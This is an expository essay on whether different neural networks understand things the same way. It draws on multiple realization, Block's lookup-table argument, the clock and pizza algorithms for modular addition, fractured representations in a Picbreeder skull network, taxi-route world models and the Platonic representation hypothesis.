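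Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that two physically different systems are a case of multiple realization only if they do the same job in different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way, but a spring mousetrap and a glue trap catch mice by different means. Polger and Shapiro think many supposed cases of multiple realization are like the corkscrews. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets came to see with it. But the rewired tissue developed an organisation much like that of the normal visual areas, so this may be the same mechanism in a new place.

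These replies remove many of the easy examples, but they don't show that understanding has only one possible mechanism. The mousetraps differ even when we describe the job and the mechanism equally coarsely. The replies do show that a claim of sameness or difference needs a stated level of detail, and that we have to look at actual systems to find out how much they vary at that level.

### A machine that looks everything up

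*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that the mechanism matters even when the behaviour is right, although many mechanisms can realise the same mental state. Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A huge team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are always sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it repeats this process for the rest of the test.

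Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list would have to cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because even a clever pun would be one that someone on the team had thought of. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability at chess.

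A reply with a similar title, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, counts against its intelligence. If that is right, the example gives us no reason to look inside the machine. But the argument needs a fault in the behaviour that a bigger list couldn't repair, and such a fault is hard to find. A machine with an hour's worth of conversations would run out of replies after an hour, but Block points out that the team could prepare for a test of any length fixed in advance.

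Block's argument rules out one kind of process for an intelligent system, but it doesn't require all intelligent systems to work in the same way. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if they had been designed differently. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences. Another might first translate them into a logical notation, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

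The exact scope of the ban is less clear. Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may involve learning and general principles of problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that Block's machine and Searle's Chinese Room both lack flexibility, since they follow a fixed script, and sensitivity to meaning, since nothing in them happens because of what the symbols mean. A system could have the first without the second. Grzankowski is open-minded about what an intelligent system might be made of, but he thinks researchers need to look inside a model to find out whether it has both.

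### Do beliefs have to be separate parts?

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that our everyday idea of belief requires beliefs to be functionally discrete. This means that a person can gain or lose them one at a time, and that one can cause an action while another has no effect on it. For example, Alice might believe that she can both see her assistant and read her email at the office. If she goes, we might say that she went because of her belief about the assistant, and that her belief about the email played no part.

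Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small neural network to classify 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus one more. Each network stored everything it learned in a single set of weights, and no particular part of the second network corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

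Andy Clark replied that we should look at a network's activations rather than its weights. Even when the weights seem to have no order, the activations they produce can fall into clusters that correspond to meaningful categories. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to activations, and objected that an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing an input, whereas people keep their beliefs when they are thinking about something else. Others, including Daniel Dennett, hold that talk of beliefs describes patterns in what a person does and would do, so it doesn't commit us to separate inner parts.

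A pattern spread over many neurons can still hold items that can be read and changed separately. In a simple example, the number 1 stands for cats and 2 for dogs, while the subject of a sentence has the vector (1, 1) and the object has (1, −1). To encode "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, we multiply each animal's number by the vector for its role and add the results: 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, −1). The encoding of "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1). Neither number in (3, −1) stands for the subject alone, but half their sum is 1, so the subject is cats, and half their difference is 2, so the object is dogs. Adding (1, 1) to the vector would change the subject from cats to dogs without changing the object.

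McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, present evidence that ordinary networks learn encodings of this kind, which they call tensor product representations. They trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. For each network, they then fitted a formula that combines letters with positions to the vectors that encoded the lists. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and let the rest of the network produce the output. In ten networks trained to reverse lists, a formula that counted each letter's position from both ends gave the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time. A formula that ignored position did badly. Across four network designs and three tasks, the lowest average for the formula that counted from both ends was 97.3 per cent.

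McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven large language models. In one intervention, they edited a model's encoding of a sentence about a clever doctor helping a lawyer, moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that distributed activations can have parts that act separately. It doesn't fully answer Ramsey, Stich and Garon, because their argument was about what a network stores permanently in its weights, and this work studied how networks encode their current input.

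They also found that the networks all used the same general format, but the positions they encoded depended on the task. Networks that copied lists generally fitted a formula that counted positions from the left better than one that counted from the right, while networks that reversed lists usually fitted the right-to-left formula better.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have compared mechanisms in most detail in small networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. If 12 is at 0 degrees and each hour adds 30 degrees, then 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees.

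One way to add 9 and 5 on a clock face is to add their angles, 270 and 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. A network that represents each number as a point on the circle, (cos *a*, sin *a*), where *a* is the number's angle, can find the new point from the formulas cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* and sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*. For 9 and 5 they give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. Researchers call this the clock algorithm. To use it, the network must multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other.

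The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which is at 210 degrees and half as far from the centre as the edge of the circle. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but both inputs are at 30 degrees, so their midpoint is there too, on the edge. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, but on the same line through it. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2 are also on this line, although some are at the centre, where the lines for all the answers cross. For pairs that add up to 3, the line is 15 degrees further round. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, much like identifying a slice of pizza.

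It can do this by doubling the angle. Twice 210° is 420°, the same direction as 60°, and twice 30° is also 60°. Neurons with a ReLU can approximate the doubling because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). This method avoids multiplying the inputs together, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

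### How researchers found the two algorithms

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues identified the clock algorithm in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others, much like one of Block's tables with most of the entries missing. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other pairs right.

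The weights placed the numbers on several circles, each with a different step size from one number to the next. The later stages relied on five of these step sizes, or frequencies. A formula made of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

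Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained similar networks modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, as before. When they fixed the attention so that it did not vary with the input, the network appeared to average points instead. The two algorithms should produce different output scores. On a single circle, the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depends on how far the midpoint between the two points is from the centre, so it should be half as high for 9 + 5 as for 1 + 1. The clock algorithm's score should be the same for both.

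The network with fixed attention showed the dependence that the pizza algorithm predicts. When only one of its circles was left, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Using several circles made up for the problem with opposite numbers, as the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong's team confirmed the doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for every input, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how it does so.

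Some networks may have used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about 34 per cent placed the numbers on circles, by a strict test of circularity. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left these networks for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

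McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about a large number into problems about its factors. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock from two remainders. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 9 + 5 is 2 on the clock.

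59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but the team argues that networks do something similar. A neuron of a given frequency responds when the answer is in a group of numbers that are neighbours on that neuron's circle. Each group contains many possible answers, but a network can find the right one by combining groups from several frequencies. The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In both clock and pizza networks, the input to almost every first-layer neuron was close to a sum of two waves, one for each number being added. In many networks, the team could replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The team compares the two kinds of network to two programs that run the same search, one using a list and the other a queue.

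However, the abstraction is easy to satisfy. The proof that neurons respond to groups of neighbouring numbers works for any neuron whose input follows such waves, so once the team had found the waves, the rest was almost bound to fit. Most of the evidence for a common algorithm is therefore evidence for the waves. That evidence is fairly broad. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures. It is less clear whether the abstraction would fit all of the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues found.

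Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, later argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network are alike in their details too. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the earlier study and examined the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency. These inputs should lie on a ring if a network adds angles, or spread over a disc if it averages points. They formed a disc in both networks. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the team concluded that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

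The networks still varied somewhat. In those that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their vectors, the inputs formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. The team counts this as the same family because the disc is a flattened image of the doughnut. A matching disc in one layer also doesn't explain why Zhong's two main examples differed so much on another test, which measured how similarly small changes to each number's vector affected the output. The average similarity was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network.

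### Choosing a level of description

McCracken and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they were describing networks at different levels. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and how it physically carries out that algorithm. If solving the same problem were enough to share an understanding, a table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would understand as much as any of these networks. Requiring the same weights would mean that hardly any two networks shared an understanding of anything. We need to compare them at a level somewhere in between, and how detailed it should be depends on what we want to predict.

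The difference between the two people's methods for adding 47 and 38 matters when they make a mistake. Someone who forgets to carry the one gets 75. Someone who adds 50 and 38, then adds three instead of subtracting it, gets 91. A teacher would correct them differently, even though both understand addition. Similarly, a clock network and a pizza network that both get every sum right would fail on different sums if damage left each with only one circle. We can ignore this difference if we only want to know whether an intact network can add, but an engineer has to account for it to predict the network's failures.

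A level of description can also be too coarse. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a different algorithm from those trained on addition, because nearly all frequencies were present instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent difference came from using an analysis designed for addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network is adding on a circle.

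Bechtel and Mundale could welcome this result, since an apparent difference in mechanism disappeared under a better description. But under that description, a network that multiplies modulo 7 uses the same algorithm as one that adds modulo 6, because the exponents start again from 0 after 5. The same point on the circle stands for 6 in the first network and 3 in the second. Only the first is multiplying, so to understand the same thing, two systems need states that stand for the same things as well as a shared algorithm.

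## Does a system understand a concept less well if it holds it in several pieces?

One shopkeeper's spreadsheet might keep the sales tax rate in a single cell that every price formula refers to, while another's might have the rate typed into each of 40 formulas. Both spreadsheets give the right prices until the rate changes. The second shopkeeper then has to correct 40 formulas instead of one cell, and any they miss will keep using the old rate.

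Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that most neural networks are more like the spreadsheet with 40 copies. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that these networks' representations have two faults. A representation is fractured if the network splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, an image generator's representation is entangled if the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background. The ideal representation is unified, with one function for each important capability, and factored, with independent capabilities kept apart. A unified representation of a concept is what we have been calling a single internal copy.

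### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre of the image, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. Plotting the activation of any neuron inside the network at every pixel gives a similar picture for that neuron. Nobody could make such complete records for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

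One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that drew them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. One line of descent led to a skull, although the site had set no target. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, and gave a second network the same layout but random weights. They then trained the second network to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, its skull looked identical to the original.

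The neurons behind them look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns. It seems to have no representation of the symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, and the skull's two sides match only in the finished picture.

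Whether a system holds a concept in one piece or several can matter when a weight changes. Suppose one network computes the distance |*x*| from the midline and multiplies it by a weight *w*, while another computes *a* ReLU(*x*) + *b* ReLU(−*x*), so that *a* scales the right side and *b* the left. If all three weights are 1, both networks output |*x*| everywhere. Doubling *w* doubles the first network's output on both sides, while doubling *a* doubles the second network's output only on the right, to 2 at *x* = 1, and leaves it at 1 at *x* = −1.

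Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the skull networks and found the same contrast. One weight in the Picbreeder network controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in meaningless ways. A Picbreeder apple network likewise has a weight that swings the stem around, but in its trained copy, changing a weight alters the stem, body and colour together.

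The trained network might look messy only because its neurons are the wrong axes to inspect, since rotating the axes can hide an orderly representation. To check, the team plotted each layer again along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and found only slightly more order. When they changed the weights along random directions, which favours no particular set of axes, the Picbreeder skull still changed sensibly and the trained one still broke. Trained networks that used only ReLU neurons were just as disorderly.

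The comparison favours Picbreeder in one respect. Its networks descend from many generations of random changes, and people kept only those whose pictures they liked. A network that small changes tended to ruin would have left few descendants. Picbreeder therefore selected for networks that survive the kind of change the test makes, whereas gradient descent never changes a weight at random. The experiment proves that networks with very different internal organisation can behave identically, but it provides less evidence about how easily the trained network could learn something new through further training. A more direct test would train both networks on a second skull and compare how quickly they learned it.

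### The predicted costs

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be most harmful where training data are scarce. A network that learned separate procedures for adding in different contexts may have none that fits an unfamiliar problem, whereas it could still apply a single general procedure. They therefore predict that large models will perform poorly at the frontier of human knowledge, where little text exists.

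Holding a concept in several pieces should make a system less creative, because a new design usually keeps most of the regularities of an old one. Someone who imagines a butterfly with one small wing would still shrink the usual pattern to fit it. Learning should also be slower, because improving one piece leaves the others unchanged. If a model does arithmetic by one mechanism in calculus and by another in physics, a better method learned in calculus won't help with physics. A model that had to learn continually would face this problem repeatedly.

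Much of the evidence that Kumar and colleagues give about large models comes from behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-3 had different procedures for adding different kinds of object. But a single adding procedure would make the same mistake if an earlier stage passed it a wrong number, and we can't tell from the answers alone which happened. Researchers have since looked inside another model that Kumar and colleagues cite, one that gives directions in Manhattan.

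### Good directions and a strange map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys. They treated Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each journey as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. Given new pairs of start and destination, all three produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

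Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be open to both, so the team checked whether each model accepted the same ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50, the shortest-route model 0.10 and the traffic model 0.05.

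The team also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they drew another map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the first map's flaws.

Finally, they introduced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model coped much better, completing 51 per cent of journeys even when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Still, Vafa concluded in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that the AI "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

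Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy, from one layer's activations, that the taxi was there. The model also used this information. To test this, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the vector for another intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the right move from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used the vectors of random intersections. In 89 per cent of cases, they could also recover which intersection a given move would lead to.

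The model made errors because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on the map. It packs 4,516 intersection vectors into a small part of its activation space, so the vectors overlap. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which seldom happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens. The vector for a different intersection can then become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 of the paired routes from Vafa's stricter test. The activations identified the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When the team strengthened the correct position signal after each move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

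In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this model is entangled but not obviously fractured. It has one good map, but the map's entries interfere with each other. The incoherent map that Vafa's team drew from the routes it produced did not closely match the map inside the model.

Their verdict is better supported for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1 per cent in the traffic model to the same standard. These results don't rule out a map in a format the method can't detect, but both models also failed nearly every journey in a severe detour test. The shortest-route model is therefore the better example of excellent performance without a good map.

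### Several mechanisms at once

A model can also contain several mechanisms that contribute to the same answer. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that this is normal in language models and need not prevent understanding. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it.

Understanding a concept involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers raised this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

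State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as "Marie Curie was a physicist," and tracks facts that change. For example, when researchers altered a disc in the Othello network's internal map of the board, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Principled understanding, the highest tier, connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that first memorised sums on a clock face and later learned to add angles.

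These achievements exist alongside much simpler mechanisms, including memorised text and rules of thumb. Even a correct sum can involve several mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92 while others work out the last digit. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Kumar and colleagues cite this as evidence of fracture, but estimating the total and finding its last digit are different parts of one calculation. People who add in columns also work out the last digit separately. A model that used one set of mechanisms to add prices and another to add distances would be better evidence of fracture.

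Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture of mechanisms makes language models harder to trust, because a simple mechanism can override a sound one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible, because other mechanisms respond to the content. A correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and a safety check that examines one mechanism may miss another.

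A model's mechanisms for recitation and reasoning can be at least partly separable. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment that distinguished weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed the model's recitation of memorised text but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

### When extra copies help

People use several mechanisms too. If you close one eye, you lose the depth information that comes from comparing the two eyes' images, but you can still judge distance from the apparent sizes of things and from which objects hide others. We don't conclude that people have a poor grasp of distance because the brain has several ways to judge it. Beckmann and Queloz note that people rely heavily on shortcuts and competing processes. They think the main difference is that people can override their shortcuts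 and look for a few principles that explain many facts.

Redundancy can make a system more reliable. Suppose three mechanisms each give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the system gives the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If all three always fail on the same questions, the probability is still 0.9. Extra copies help only to the extent that they fail separately, and entanglement makes separate failures less likely.

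This kind of redundancy helps the random-walk model. It tracks the taxi's position using a record of several recent positions, so it can often recover after misidentifying an intersection. It also gives similar vectors to intersections that allow the same turns, which makes many mistakes harmless.

Extra copies of a concept cause problems when the concept has to change. The spreadsheet with 40 copies of the tax rate works correctly until the government announces a new rate, and it would even survive damage to one formula better than a spreadsheet that lost its only copy. On an ability-based account of understanding, having several copies is a defect only if it makes the system less able to do something, such as apply a correction everywhere it is relevant. On a model-based account, the way the system organises the concept can matter in itself. The trained skull network might then understand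 skulls less well than the Picbreeder network, even though both draw the same skull, because nothing inside the trained network represents the fact that the two sides match.

### Original mathematics from trained networks

Kumar and colleagues end their paper by imagining two students who both excel in a mathematics olympiad. One becomes a great mathematician, and the other never achieves anything new. The researchers worry that large models may be like the second student.

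In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). AI models have settled other open problems since. These models were trained by gradient descent, so ordinary training doesn't prevent original work at the frontier of mathematics.

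This counts against the prediction of clumsiness, but it doesn't show how the model represents mathematics. A proof is an output, and the skull experiment shows that a disorderly network can produce a perfect output. The model may have unified representations of points and distances, because its training data covered geometry thoroughly, and may have combined them in a new way. Or it may have several overlapping versions of these concepts and make up for their faults by trying many approaches and checking each one. Checking works especially well in mathematics, where a wrong step is easier to identify than a weak idea in a novel. The proof also doesn't show whether a better-organised model could have found it with less data or computation.

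Kumar and colleagues warn that fracture can persist after its outward signs have gone. That may be true, but behaviour can't test the hypothesis if failures count for it and successes never count against it. Evidence from inside large models is still mixed. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, note that language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week in orderly geometric patterns, which suggests good representations of those topics. They also cite a finding that GPT-5 became 18.3 per cent worse at following instructions when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little.

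### Training networks towards regular representations

Sheppard's team, which includes two of the researchers behind the skull experiment, has also tried to improve representations without giving up gradient descent. They train a small second network, a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. The organizer compresses the main network's activations into as few as two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The main network learns to minimise

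*L* = *L*(task) + *λL*(reconstruction),

where *λ* sets how much the reconstruction error counts. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the main network has a reason to produce them. The team rescales the activations first, so that the network can't reduce the error just by making them smaller. The organizer itself learns only from the activations that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones, and the main network would have less reason to change them.

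With the organizer, some networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed more symmetrical neurons and still produced a good picture, though they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random starting weights and the settings.

Sheppard and colleagues measured the benefit more precisely on division modulo 97. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted the training steps it needed to get at least 99 per cent of the other half right. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 steps. Adding the best organizer cut this about 12-fold, to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell about 114-fold, from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000. Two of the eight runs with that organizer never reached 99 per cent, but another version reached it in all eight, with a median of 16,000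 steps. The organizer also adds computation to every step, so it saves proportionally less computing time than steps.

These results support the prediction about generalisation, at least in a small network. But the ordinary transformer also reached 99 per cent in the end, so ordinary training delayed generalisation but didn't prevent it. Part of the gain may come just from limiting how much the activations can vary. An organizer with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regular patterns, still made training two to three times faster in some versions. Sheppard and colleagues expect benefits for creativity and continual learning, but these experiments didn't measure either.

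The experiments also test regularity more than whether a concept has a single copy. One of the butterfly networks had many regular neurons that duplicated one another. Its organizer reconstructs each neuron's pattern separately, so ten copies of a simple pattern are as easy to handle as one, and nothing penalizes the main network for duplication. To find out whether the number of copies matters, researchers would need networks that are equally accurate and regular but have different numbers of copies of a concept. They could then teach each network something new about the concept in one context and see whether it applied the lesson in others.

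## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same data. They may still represent the same things in the same way. If they do, researchers who work out how one model represents dogs or dates can apply the result to other models.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on similar data. They had found neurons that detect edges and curves in several image networks with different designs, including some trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They cautioned that these simple features might be exceptions, and that most features might not recur across networks. Detecting edges is close to the best way to summarise a small patch of any photograph,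 so finding edge detectors in many networks is weak evidence that those networks also represent more complex things, such as dogs, in the same way.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a model trained on enough of either should learn the same representation of the events behind them.

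They expect this partly because every task a model does rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that does many tasks. A larger model is also more likely to reach the best one. Where several would work equally well, training tends to favour the simpler ones.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. They consider models that learn which observations tend to occur close together. Such a model gives each observation a vector, and the dot product of two vectors comes to equal, up to a constant,

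log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

which measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 10 per cent of all minutes, and both occur in 5 per cent. Chance alone would put them together in 1 per cent, so the dot product is log 5. If every event had exactly one photograph and one caption, this number would be the same for photographs as for captions, and an image model and a text model would learn the same dot products. Real photographs and captions don't match up like this. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech, and two models can't fully converge if they receive different information.

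Some evidence that separately trained networks arrive at similar representations comes from stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network still works, the two representations are compatible. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi showed in 2015 that this works for a network trained on objects and one trained on places, especially in the early layers. Other researchers have found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual pattern in a range of vision models. Language models even learn distances between colour words that resemble people's judgments of how similar the colours are.

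Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of vision models. But the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

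### What the similarity scores measure

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron would miss representations that match only after a rotation, so researchers usually compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten that the language model placed nearest. If two of the ten items are on both lists, that picture scores 0.2, and the final score is the average over all pictures. A score of 0.16 is well above the 0.01 or so expected from random lists, but it means that the models agree on fewer than two neighbours in ten on average.

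Other measures ignore different kinds of variation between representations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of one network's activations that correlate with weighted sums of the other's. Its average score is 1 whenever an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the main directions in which the activations vary, and it ignores rotations but not uneven stretching. Suppose a network places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the input at (1, 0) is the nearest to the one at (0, 0). If another network stretches the horizontal axis by four, the input at (1, 0) moves to (4, 0), and the one at (0, 2) becomes the nearest. CCA would treat the two networks as identical, but a comparison of nearest neighbours would not.

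Network size can also distort the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wide layers contain many numbers, some of which will correlate by chance, and that this raises measures such as CKA even for unrelated networks. Depth can raise scores too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the models have 12 and 24 layers, the reported score is the highest of 288.

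To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole search many times. They set a threshold *τ* at the score that unrelated data exceeded only 5 per cent of the time. They then rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if it was below *τ*. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but with the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

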